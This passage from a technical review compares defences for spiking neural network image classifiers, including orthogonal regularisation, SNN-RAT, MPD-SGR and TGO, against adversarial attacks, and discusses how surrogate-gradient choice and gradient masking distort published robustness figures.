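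The number of time steps has less influence. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, *MPD-SGR* gives these results for the two defences:

| Time steps | Orthogonal only: clean / FGSM / PGD | SNN-RAT: clean / FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.49 / 25.18 / 0.88 | 91.41 / 45.00 / 22.95 |
| 4 | 92.45 / 23.86 / 0.87 | 91.08 / 43.80 / 20.63 |
| 2 | 92.22 / 18.17 / 0.33 | 90.71 / 40.26 / 19.18 |

These neurons have no leak, so a constant difference in input can change the potential by up to four times as much over eight time steps as over two. Robust accuracy still rises slightly with more steps, perhaps because the clean signal accumulates too. The corresponding SNN-RAT results for WideResNet-16 at two time steps are unusable because the printed row repeats the row without adversarial training.

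### The regulariser on top of adversarial training

Two papers provide cleaner comparisons because they train adversarially with and without the regulariser under otherwise similar settings. Wang and colleagues averaged results over three runs of 300 epochs with four time steps. Ding, Pan and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, trained for 100 epochs with eight time steps and used neurons with an adjustable leak.

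The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the regulariser is added. The last two columns are for PGD with 7 and 40 steps at a budget of 8/255.

| Study | Network and data | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (2022) | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | −1.30 | +4.53 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | +0.12 | +2.75 | +1.25 |
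| Wang and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | +1.49 | +2.84 | −0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | −0.98 | +2.46 | +1.63 |
| Ding, Pan and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | −0.46 | +4.26 | +0.63 |
| Ding, Pan and colleagues | WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | +1.22 | +3.07 | −1.92 |
| Ding, Pan and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | +2.59 | +6.92 | +2.13 |
| Ding, Pan and colleagues | WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | +0.71 | +3.55 | +0.14 |

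Ding, Pan and colleagues repeated their four comparisons with an added penalty on disturbed membrane potentials. The regulariser again raised clean accuracy, by 0.32 to 2.48 points. Under 40-step PGD, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.48 points to a gain of 2.32.

Across the eleven later comparisons, the regulariser raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, so the 1.30-point drop in 2022 is not a general rule. It also raised accuracy under seven-step PGD by an average of 3.7 points, but under 40-step PGD by only 0.1. Much of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from slowing the attack, and an attacker can undo it by running more steps.

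One of the gains at seven steps is also doubtful. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 without the regulariser, Wang and colleagues report 8.30% accuracy under seven-step PGD but 9.62% under ten-step PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. If the true seven-step accuracy is at least 9.62%, the regulariser improves it by at most 1.5 points.

It is unclear why the regulariser raised clean accuracy in most of the reruns but lowered it in 2022. Ding, Pan and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, twice that of 2022, and split the loss equally between clean and perturbed images. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, their adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.44 points, and the regulariser recovered 2.59 of them. Orthogonal weights may help a network that has difficulty fitting the harder training data. The L2 penalty may also have limited the other network's accuracy.

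The baseline figures also need checking when comparing these papers. Ding, Pan and colleagues list SNN-RAT at 17.81% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under seven-step PGD. The 2022 SNN-RAT paper reports that number for a different iterated attack with a rate-based gradient, and reports 10.38% for PGD with backpropagation through time.

### Accuracy under random noise

Ding and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise at the same nominal strength as their attacks, 8/255:

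| Network and data | Undefended: clean → noisy | Loss in points | SNN-RAT: clean → noisy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 93.06 → 90.77 | 2.29 | 90.74 → 90.31 | 0.43 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.38 → 83.08 | 11.30 | 92.69 → 91.35 | 1.34 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 73.33 → 66.77 | 6.56 | 70.89 → 66.01 | 4.88 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.33 → 49.86 | 25.47 | 69.32 → 66.28 | 3.04 |

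SNN-RAT reduces the accuracy lost to noise in every case. This reduction is much larger than the loss of clean accuracy for WideResNet-16 but smaller for VGG-11, where the undefended network remains slightly more accurate even on noisy images. The ablation did not include noise, so the gains could come from weight regularisation, adversarial training or both.

Noise is much less harmful than an attack of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 typically has a length of about 1.74. An FGSM perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has the same length. The undefended VGG-11 correctly classifies 90.77% of images with the noise and 12.78% with the attack.

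A constraint on the worst case is also a poor guide to the effect of noise. If every input to a layer receives independent noise of standard deviation ς, the noise in the layer's output has a root-mean-square length of ς times the square root of the sum of squared weights. A matrix with one large singular value can therefore produce the same root-mean-square noise as an orthogonal matrix, just as the two can have the same weight decay penalty. This is true even though the first matrix has a larger spectral norm, which helps an attacker.

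In *MPD-SGR*, the regulariser alone gave poor protection against noise. VGG-11 had a clean accuracy of 72.82% on CIFAR-100, but Gaussian noise of strength 0.1 reduced it to 24.73%, a loss of 48.09 points. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 reduced it to 49.86%. The paper reports this second loss as 23.86 points, but its accuracies give 22.96.

These results do not contradict those of 2022, because the nominal noise strength is 3.2 times as large and the network had no adversarial training. The formula in *MPD-SGR* could also mean that 0.1 is the variance of the noise, in which case its standard deviation would be 0.32, ten times the 2022 level. The smaller loss under uniform noise fits either reading, since uniform noise in that range has a standard deviation of 0.058.

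The noise comparison in *MPD-SGR* also includes neither an undefended network nor one with L2. It shows that the regulariser does not protect VGG-11 against strong noise, but not whether an unregularised network would have done better or worse.

### Why limiting gain should cost clean accuracy

A network must amplify small differences to tell similar images apart. Suppose the spikes from two images of different classes differ in one input to a layer. If the layer's spectral norm is 1, the resulting differences in potential have a Euclidean norm of at most 1. If they are spread evenly over 64 neurons, each neuron's potential differs by at most 0.125, so only neurons within 0.125 of the threshold can respond differently.

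An unconstrained layer could give that input a weight of 1 to all 64 neurons. The difference between the images would then be much easier to detect, but an attacker who changed the same input would also have eight times as much effect, because the weights amplify both changes equally. A constrained network has to combine evidence from more inputs or more time steps. In this example, a neuron without leak would need eight steps to build up a difference of 1.

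Full orthogonality also requires every direction that passes through the layer to have the same gain. An unconstrained layer could amplify the shape of an object and weaken differences in lighting, whereas an orthogonal layer can only keep a direction at full strength or discard it. A layer with 576 inputs and 64 outputs still has considerable freedom because it discards 512 dimensions, but a square layer discards none.

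Both arguments apply to the map after batch normalisation, whose learned scales can restore some of the gain and make some directions stronger than others, which may be why the measured losses in clean accuracy are small. Orthogonal weights can also make training easier, so clean accuracy could rise or fall overall, and the reruns show both.

### Finding the cause of a drop in clean accuracy

When a regularised network is less accurate on clean images, the constraint may have limited what it can learn. The network may also need longer training, or the learning rate and β may suit it badly. Different measurements separate these explanations:

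| Measurement | Constraint limits the network | Training is too short | Settings are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | Levels off at a lower value | Still rising at the end | Low or unstable |
| Training two or three times as long | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap mostly remains |
| Tuning the learning rate and β | Gap remains | Gap may shrink | Gap shrinks |
| Allowing larger singular values | Clean accuracy rises | Little change | Little change |

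If the regularised network matches the unregularised one on training images but does worse on test images, the problem is generalisation, and longer training may make it worse.

Tuning the learning rate separately matters because L2 and the orthogonal correction affect the speed of training. When batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights halves their gradient, so each update changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. L2 keeps shrinking the weights, which makes these relative changes larger, while the orthogonal correction pulls each row of weights towards a length of 1. Two networks with the same nominal learning rate can therefore learn at different speeds.

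The last test in the table needs a small change to the correction:

W → W − β(WWᵀW − c²W)

This pulls the non-zero singular values towards c instead of 1. If the limit on gain causes the drop in clean accuracy, raising c from 1 to 2 should improve clean accuracy and reduce robustness. Batch normalisation would cancel the change, so the test requires a network without it or a constraint on the effective weights. A simpler check is to switch the correction off for the last few epochs. If clean accuracy recovers as the singular values spread out, the constraint was probably reducing it.

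A full comparison would include a network with neither L2 nor the orthogonal correction, values of β below 0.001, and several seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.34 points between runs, five runs of each network give a standard error of about 0.22 points for the difference. That is enough to detect a one-point drop in clean accuracy, but detecting a 0.3-point drop would require many more runs.

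## Testing a regularised network against stronger attacks

A spiking network can have high robust accuracy because it is stable, or only because the attacker chose a poor surrogate for the true gradient, which is zero almost everywhere.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on undefended networks by running seven-step PGD at 8/255 with three kinds of gradient. For the conversion-based attack, they replaced every spiking neuron with a ReLU unit, kept the weights and computed the perturbation on the resulting conventional network. The other two attacks used the gradients from SNN-RAT's adversarial training, one computed through average firing rates and the other through time.

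| Undefended network | Converted network | Firing rates | Through time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 37.30% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 38.65% | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 43.87% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

The undefended VGG-11 would look more robust on CIFAR-10 than SNN-RAT, which kept 21.16% accuracy under PGD through time, if the first column were the only evidence. This is gradient masking, which occurs here because the conversion-based gradient comes from a different network and poorly approximates the spiking network's gradient.

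Attacks that use gradients through time are not always the strongest either. Under one-step FGSM, the same VGG-11 kept 12.78% accuracy when the attack used gradients through time and 10.59% when it used gradients through firing rates.

### The shape and width of the surrogate

A gradient through time also needs a surrogate derivative at every spike. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, attacked the trained SNN-RAT network from 2022 with many different surrogates. One family is triangular:

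surrogate derivative = max(0, w − |m − θ|) / w²

where m is the membrane potential, θ the threshold and w the width. The usual choice, and the one used to train SNN-RAT, is w = 1. The table shows the derivative at three potentials for a threshold of 1, and the accuracy of SNN-RAT on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255.

| Width w | At potential 0.9975 | At 0.6 | At 0.3 | SNN-RAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
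| 0.25 | 3.96 | 0 | 0 | 90.15% |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.40 | 0 | 82.20% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 45.01% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 39.27% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 43.23% |

A narrow surrogate passes gradient only through neurons already close to their thresholds, so little or none reaches the pixels. At w = 0.25 the attack does about as much damage as the random noise in the 2022 tests, which left SNN-RAT at 90.31% accuracy. A very wide surrogate gives a neuron at 0.3 almost the same gradient as one at 0.9975, although a small perturbation is far more likely to flip the second.

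Among the gradients tried on SNN-RAT, an exponential surrogate gave the strongest attack, reducing accuracy to 36.91%. The straight-through estimator, which treats each spike as if it were the membrane potential, was among the weakest and left accuracy at 90.14%.

The best surrogate for an attack also differs between networks. Özdenizci and Legenstein built their own robust VGG-11 by converting an adversarially trained conventional network. The strongest single surrogate against it was triangular with w = 0.5, which reduced accuracy to 39.25%, compared with 53.61% for the training surrogate. The same width barely affects SNN-RAT.

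This matters for any weight constraint, because changing the weights can change how far the potentials lie from the threshold. A fixed surrogate may then suit the unregularised network better than the regularised one, which would make the regularised network look more robust than it is.

### Fitting the surrogate to the network

An attacker can also derive the surrogate from the network under attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a potential-dependent surrogate, a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation σ of the membrane potentials:

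surrogate derivative = 1/(√(2π) σ) · exp(−(m − θ − σ/2)² / (2σ²))

If the potentials are widely spread, the curve is flatter and includes neurons further from the threshold. Most neurons stay below the threshold, and the shift of σ/2 keeps them from dominating the gradient.

The attacker needs the weights, the architecture and the firing rule, and could learn them by obtaining a neuromorphic device that runs the network. The device does not store the surrogate used in training, but keeping that surrogate secret does not protect the network because the attack does not need it.

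PGD at 8/255 against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 succeeded on 28.23% of images when the attack used the surrogate gradient from training, and on 62.16% when it used the potential-dependent surrogate. The network's clean accuracy was 90.65%. If the success rates refer to correctly classified images, changing the surrogate alone lowers robust accuracy from about 65% to 34%.

The fitted surrogate is not always best. On an undefended VGG-11 at 2/255, attacks using it succeeded on 39.20% of images, compared with 41.07% for the training surrogate and 48.12% for HART, a 2024 attack that combines information from firing rates and spike times. The fitted surrogate is therefore more useful alongside other surrogates than in place of them.

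### Ensemble attacks

Özdenizci and Legenstein deal with the uncertainty by repeating each attack with 19 gradients: 16 surrogates of three shapes, the straight-through estimator, the firing-rate gradient and a conversion-based one. They count the attack on an image as successful if any of the 19 attempts succeeds. This is a fair measure of what a white-box attacker can do, because such an attacker can run a copy of the network privately and submit only the perturbation that works.

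Under FGSM, the ensemble left SNN-RAT with 32.80% accuracy, about four points less than the strongest single surrogate did, so different surrogates break different images. However, the ensemble needs more computation: a 20-step PGD attack with 19 surrogate gradients takes up to 380 gradient computations per image, while the attack in the 2022 paper took seven. Schmolli and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble for their pruned networks.

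Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, combine several surrogate gradients in a single attack. They find that an attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate gradient, even against adversarially trained networks.

### Attacks that need no gradient from the target

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target. It uses less information than a white-box attack, so it should be weaker. If it is stronger, the white-box gradient is masked.

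This happened with three of Özdenizci and Legenstein's own converted networks. The three results in each row of the table are for 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The transfer attack uses the conventional network they converted into the target.

| Adversarial training of the conventional network | White-box, training surrogate | Transfer attack | White-box, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.42% | 29.81% | 13.18% |
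| TRADES | 62.03% | 38.18% | 19.65% |
| MART, which emphasises misclassified images | 49.90% | 32.26% | 17.79% |

With the training surrogate alone, the TRADES network would have appeared three times as robust as it is under the ensemble.

Query-based attacks don't use gradients. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes to the image, checks the network's output scores and keeps the changes that help the attack. It exposed many weaknesses in the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that gradient-based attacks had missed. At 2/255, Square Attack succeeded on 44.79% of images, while PGD with the potential-dependent surrogate succeeded on only 10.68%. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, reached 21.56%.

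At 8/255 the order reversed, with 62.16% for PGD and 56.54% for Square Attack, so testing only at that budget would not have revealed the gradient masking. The network had been adversarially trained at 2/255, the same budget at which the gradient attack failed. SNN-RAT also trains at 2/255, so a query-based test at that budget would be especially informative.

### SNN-RAT under stronger attacks

Özdenizci and Legenstein first confirmed the published PGD results for SNN-RAT using the training surrogate. They then attacked the same trained networks with the ensemble, again at 8/255.

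| Attack | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, training surrogate (published) | 21.16% | 11.31% |
| PGD, 7 steps, ensemble | 13.47% | 7.76% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ensemble | 10.06% | 6.04% |
| PGD, 40 steps, ensemble | 9.45% | 5.84% |
| Auto-PGD, ensemble | 9.07% | 5.22% |
| Auto-PGD aimed at nine other classes in turn, ensemble | 7.69% | 4.72% |
| PGD, 20 steps, rate-gradient attack | 17.98% | 7.72% |

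Accuracy falls from 45.01% under FGSM with the training surrogate to 10.06% under the 20-step ensemble attack because the attack uses both more steps and more surrogates. With FGSM, the ensemble alone lowers accuracy to 32.80%. For PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy drops 11.10 points below the published figure, with 7.69 points due to the other surrogates and 3.41 to the longer attack. Increasing the steps from 20 to 40 lowers accuracy by only another 0.61 points.

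The rate-gradient attack in the last row comes from a 2023 paper by Bu and colleagues. Testing with this attack alone would have overstated the robustness of SNN-RAT on CIFAR-10 by almost eight points compared with the ensemble.

The 2022 tests had shown none of the usual warning signs. PGD was stronger than FGSM, and white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones. Özdenizci and Legenstein argue that such checks are not enough for a spiking network. The SNN-RAT results support this argument, since the method passed both checks but its measured robustness on CIFAR-10 still fell by more than half under stronger attacks.

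The ensemble results show no obvious sign of gradient masking. SNN-RAT's accuracy was far higher under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, at 46.3% on CIFAR-10 and 17.5% on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 queries per image.

SNN-RAT still provides some protection, since an undefended VGG-11 kept 0.00% accuracy under the same 20-step ensemble. But its lower robust accuracy means that a larger share of inputs must be attacked before SNN-RAT improves overall accuracy. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy is 10.06% instead of 21.16%, that share rises from 10% to 19%. For WideResNet-16 on CIFAR-100, it rises from 35% to 50%.

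Özdenizci and Legenstein were proposing a competing defence, which is some reason for caution. However, the ensemble reduced their own networks' accuracy at least as much as SNN-RAT's. Under FGSM, their standard converted network led SNN-RAT by 8.6 points with the training surrogate and by 1.1 points with the ensemble.

### How much of the protection comes from the regulariser

These results do not separate the effect of the orthogonal correction from that of adversarial training. In the closest comparison, on TinyImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Özdenizci and Legenstein tested SNN-RAT alongside a baseline trained with the 2022 paper's mixed adversarial training, apparently without the regulariser.

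| Neuron | Defence | Clean | FGSM ensemble | 20-step PGD ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Adversarial training | 54.29% | 19.21% | 14.55% |
| No leak | SNN-RAT | 52.76% | 22.39% | 16.63% |
| Leak factor 0.99 | Adversarial training | 55.92% | 17.51% | 12.42% |
| Leak factor 0.99 | SNN-RAT | 54.47% | 19.66% | 11.37% |

SNN-RAT is 2.08 points more accurate under PGD with non-leaky neurons and 1.05 points less accurate with leaky ones. Its clean accuracy is about 1.5 points lower in both cases. The leaky neurons also subtract the threshold after a spike instead of resetting to zero, so the leak may not explain the reversal. The differences are small enough that other training runs could change them.

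These figures fit the reruns with 40 PGD steps, where the regulariser's average gain was close to zero. The correction may add a little to adversarial training, but the evidence under strong attacks does not show a consistent gain.

Later attack papers add little evidence on this point. Xu and colleagues test four forms of adversarial training, none of which is SNN-RAT. The paper on potential-dependent surrogates cites SNN-RAT but attacks only undefended networks and the adversarially trained ResNet-18. The most recent results on the regulariser come from defence papers, such as the 2026 rerun by Wang and colleagues.

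### Inputs and networks with few tests

The tests of SNN-RAT described so far use ordinary images with direct coding. Spiking networks are also suited to event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete images. Many neuromorphic chips accept this input only as frames of zeros and ones. An attacker can then only flip entries, so a budget of 8/255 has no meaning and the natural budget is the number of flips.

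*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* describes an attack for such frames:

1. Use the gradient to select a small number of promising entries.
2. Flip each one separately, run the network and measure how the loss really changes.
3. Keep the flips that help, and repeat with more candidates until the network makes an error.
4. Remove flips that turn out to be unnecessary.

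The second step makes the attack less dependent on the surrogate because it measures the response of the spiking network itself. On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 82% of the tested images with fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the entries.

The attack needed a median of 105.5 flips against a network without leak and 402 against one with a leak factor of 0.25. None of the networks in these experiments had a weight constraint, but because leak made such a large difference, anyone testing a constraint on event data should use the same leak factor in the networks with and without it.

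Event data would also test the theory behind the orthogonal regulariser more directly. With binary frames, the first layer receives spikes, so the spiking Lipschitz constant applies to that layer too, which it does not with direct coding.

A newer kind of attack, from 2026, only moves spikes in time, so the number of spikes at each pixel stays the same. Moving one spike to an empty time step changes two entries of the record, however far the spike moves, so the squared spike train distance is 2. Gradients through average firing rates are useless for this attack because they predict that moving a spike has no effect. Orthogonal weights limit how strongly each changed entry affects the potentials, but they do not prevent a shifted spike from changing which neurons fire first. None of the work discussed here tests weight regularisers against such attacks.

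Large datasets and spiking transformers are another gap in testing. A spiking transformer with 84.28% clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, had no defence against PGD at 8/255. PGD succeeded on every image when it used the potential-dependent surrogate, but on only 2.84% when it used the rate gradient. Testing with the rate gradient alone would have made the transformer seem almost invulnerable.

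TinyImageNet is the largest of these tests for SNN-RAT. Computation is one obstacle to larger tests. Training SNN-RAT on CIFAR-10 with eight time steps took about 23 hours, and Özdenizci and Legenstein found adversarial training from scratch on TinyImageNet infeasible with 30 time steps.

### A checklist for a credible test

- Search over surrogate shapes and widths separately for each network. Changing only the width moved SNN-RAT's accuracy under FGSM from 90.15% to 39.27%.
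- Count an image as broken if any gradient succeeds. The best single surrogate missed about four points' worth of SNN-RAT's errors.
- Include gradients through time as well as through firing rates. The rate-gradient attack almost completely failed on the spiking transformer.
- Increase the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling. Seven steps were too few for SNN-RAT, even with the ensemble.
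- Run a transfer attack and a query-based attack. If either is stronger than the white-box attack, as with the converted networks and the ResNet-18, improve the gradient before reporting a result.
- Test several budgets, including the one used in training. The masking in the ResNet-18 was visible at 2/255 but not at 8/255.
- Compare networks that differ only in the regulariser, with the same neuron model and several seeds. On TinyImageNet, the apparent benefit changed sign when the neuron changed.
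- For event-camera input, limit the number of flipped entries and test shifts in spike timing separately. A budget per pixel value does not describe either attack.

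## Choosing between constraints on weights, gradients and membrane potentials

Several newer defences leave the weights unconstrained and instead penalise either the gradient of the output with respect to the input pixels or membrane potentials close to the firing threshold. Without adversarial training, these defences keep far more accuracy under PGD attacks than the orthogonal correction does, but some of that advantage may come from gradient masking.

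### Penalising the input gradient

Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, try to narrow the gap between a spiking network's tolerance of random noise and its much lower tolerance of attacks. They summarise the output as the probability of the true class y when only its strongest rival r competes with it:

f_y = exp(n_y) / (exp(n_y) + exp(n_r))

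Here n_y and n_r are the spike counts of the two output neurons. Random vulnerability is the average squared change in f_y when every pixel moves by a random amount between −ε and ε. Adversarial vulnerability is the largest squared change within the same limits. For small ε, their theorem states that

3 ≤ adversarial vulnerability / random vulnerability ≤ 3‖∇f_y‖₀

where ‖ ‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of the gradient.

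The proof treats the network as linear near the image. If g is the gradient, an attacker can change f_y by up to ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. A random perturbation produces a mean squared change in f_y of ε²‖g‖₂²/3, so the ratio of the attacker's squared change to the random one is 3‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂². For two pixels with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 4.8, between the limits of 3 and 6. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the upper limit is 9,216.

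A low ratio does not make a network robust. If the output depends on a single pixel, the ratio is 3 however steep the slope is. Minimising the number of non-zero entries in g is computationally intractable, so Liu and colleagues penalise ‖g‖₁ instead. This norm is proportional to the change an attacker can cause. Halving every slope halves that change but does not affect the ratio or the number of non-zero entries.

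Training on this penalty directly would require double backpropagation, which differentiates the input gradient again with respect to the weights. Liu and colleagues found that spiking networks could not be trained this way, so they estimate the penalty from a small step of size h:

loss = classification loss + λ |f_y(x + h·d) − f_y(x)| / h, with d = sign(∇f_y)

The surrogate gradient supplies only the direction d. The size of the penalty comes from running the real spiking network twice, so training cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the surrogate derivatives. With the CIFAR-10 settings, h = 0.01 and λ = 0.008, the penalty is 0.8 times the change in probability.

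This is close to adversarial training. The step has the same form as an FGSM step but raises the probability of the true class instead of lowering it. If h and the perturbation budget use the same pixel scale, the step is also larger than the budget of 2/255 (about 0.008) that Liu and colleagues use in adversarial training. They stress that they use the extra image only to measure a slope, not to compute a classification loss.

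### Reducing the share of potentials near the threshold

*MPD-SGR* penalises the share of membrane potentials for which the surrogate derivative is above zero. It models the potentials of each channel as a bell curve with mean μ, measured from the threshold, and standard deviation σ. If the surrogate derivative is non-zero within a distance γ of the threshold, the share is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

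where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method adds η times the average Ω over layers, channels and time steps to the loss. In tests of η from 0.01 to 0.1, about 0.05 gave the best balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Training can lower Ω by reducing the mean potential or by increasing the spread, and in *MPD-SGR* it did both. These changes affect stability differently. The table below covers one time step with a threshold and γ of 1, and assumes the layer doubles its spread by doubling the learned scale of its batch normalisation. The last column gives the number of neurons flipped by a very small change in the layer's input, relative to the first row.

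| Mean potential | Spread σ | Overlap Ω | Neurons firing | Relative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 16% | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.16 | 2% | 0.22 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.34 | 31% | 1.46 |

Lowering the mean makes the layer more stable but almost silences it. Doubling the scale also lowers the overlap, and therefore the penalty, but flips become more common because the layer amplifies the perturbation twice as much. A limit on the effective weights, including the learned scale, would prevent this.

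### Adding a margin and random firing

Wang and colleagues propose Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), which penalises individual potentials instead of a fitted curve. For a margin δ around the threshold θ, the penalty for each layer is the average over neurons and time steps of

max(0, δ − |V − θ|)

where V is the potential. With a margin of 0.5, a neuron at 0.9975 incurs a penalty of 0.4975 and one at 0.3 incurs none. The penalty pushes a neuron just below the threshold down and one just above it up. Its strength λ follows half a cosine wave from zero to its maximum during training, because a strong penalty at the start harmed convergence:

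λ = 0.5 λ_max (1 − cos(π · epoch / total epochs))

Some neurons stay near the threshold because correct classification depends on it. TGO handles these by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to the potential. Raising a potential from 0.9975 to 1.0025 then increases the probability of firing from 49.8% to 50.2%, whereas without noise it always creates a spike.

But noise also makes neurons far from the threshold sensitive. Without noise, the same increase of 0.005 would not affect whether a neuron at 0.3 fires, but with noise it raises the firing probability by about 0.2 percentage points. If the potentials were spread evenly around the threshold, noise would not change the expected effect of a small perturbation. Noise helps when many potentials lie close to the threshold, which the margin is supposed to prevent.

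In an ablation on CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, the noise gave more protection for less clean accuracy. All four networks used SNN-RAT's regularised adversarial training:

| Addition | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Margin | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe the two parts as reinforcing each other, and under FGSM the combination is clearly better than either part alone. Under 40-step PGD, however, adding the margin to the noise raises robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.8 points.

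### Penalising the disturbance of potentials

Ding, Pan and colleagues constrain how much a perturbation changes the membrane potentials, rather than the values of the potentials themselves. They penalise the mean square difference between the clean and perturbed potentials in the last layer of neurons, leaving out resets. To reduce this difference further, they replace the standard neuron with one whose leak changes over time. The method needs a perturbed copy of every training image, which they create with Gaussian noise or an adversarial attack.

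### Comparing the published scores

*MPD-SGR* compares its method with the others on VGG-11 with eight time steps. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-100, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified neuron | 92.01 / 0.08 | 71.38 / 0.08 | 88.94 / 27.17 | 67.08 / 9.96 |
| Gradient sparsity | 91.04 / 8.55 | 66.76 / 8.00 | 88.26 / 28.63 | 61.26 / 17.07 |
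| *MPD-SGR* | 91.63 / 20.55 | 70.42 / 9.03 | 90.69 / 33.38 | 69.56 / 22.23 |

In the same comparison, the orthogonal correction alone stays below 1% accuracy under PGD on both datasets. Without adversarial training, *MPD-SGR* has a large lead on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it is only about one point above gradient sparsity under PGD. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training is uncertain, because the appendix gives a different figure, 90.69%, for the same network. This may be a copying error, since it matches the result with adversarial training.

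*MPD-SGR* doesn't specify whether its own method keeps the orthogonal correction, so it is unclear what the comparison with that correction isolates. The paper labels its baseline "vanilla (REG/RAT)", meaning the orthogonal correction alone or full SNN-RAT, while the loss for its own method contains only the classification loss and the overlap penalty. If the correction remains in place, the difference shows the effect of adding the overlap penalty. Otherwise, it shows the effect of replacing the correction with the penalty.

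TGO has no result for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, but its other experiments overlap with those of *MPD-SGR* at four time steps. Both papers train for 300 epochs and use two-step PGD at 2/255 for adversarial training. The neurons in *MPD-SGR* have no leak, while those in TGO have a leak factor of 0.5. The table cells again show clean accuracy and accuracy under seven-step PGD.

| Network and data | Adversarial training | *MPD-SGR* | TGO |
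|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | No | 92.22 / 8.44 | 88.79 / 11.67 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 91.34 / 38.11 | 88.16 / 42.52 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | No | 72.61 / 1.97 | 69.04 / 3.26 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 69.67 / 21.71 | 64.49 / 27.78 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | No | 69.56 / 6.90 | 69.47 / 2.30 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 67.67 / 18.23 | 65.93 / 12.83 |

On WideResNet-16, TGO loses three to five points of clean accuracy and gains one to six points under attack. On VGG-11, *MPD-SGR* is better on both measures.

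All of these comparisons come from researchers promoting their own methods, and their reruns can understate how well a rival method performs. For gradient sparsity with adversarial training on VGG-11 and CIFAR-10, *MPD-SGR* reports 28.63% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Liu and colleagues report 33.67% for their network under ten-step PGD, slightly above the 33.38% that *MPD-SGR* achieves against the shorter attack. Their clean accuracy is lower, at 85.91%, and they trained with a five-step attack instead of a two-step one. The rerun therefore seems to compare *MPD-SGR* with a milder version of gradient sparsity.

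The discrepancy is larger on CIFAR-100. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, a WideResNet-16 with gradient sparsity and adversarial training has 9.78% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Its accuracy in the original experiment is 18.11%, even though the attack there, 50-step PGD with an ensemble of gradients, should be stronger.

### Separating stability from weaker attack gradients

A penalty on surrogate derivatives weakens any attack that uses the same surrogate, whether or not the network becomes more stable. An attack with a wider surrogate can still pass gradients through membrane potentials that the penalty has moved away from the firing threshold, so a robustness test needs to include attacks with several surrogate widths.

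*MPD-SGR* reports no results against an ensemble attack. Its main evidence against gradient masking is a black-box test, in which the attack comes from a substitute network trained without regularisation. This attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, and *MPD-SGR* improved accuracy under both. The paper also reports that the method passes a five-item checklist for masked gradients. But SNN-RAT passed similar checks, and an ensemble attack later cut its measured robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than half.

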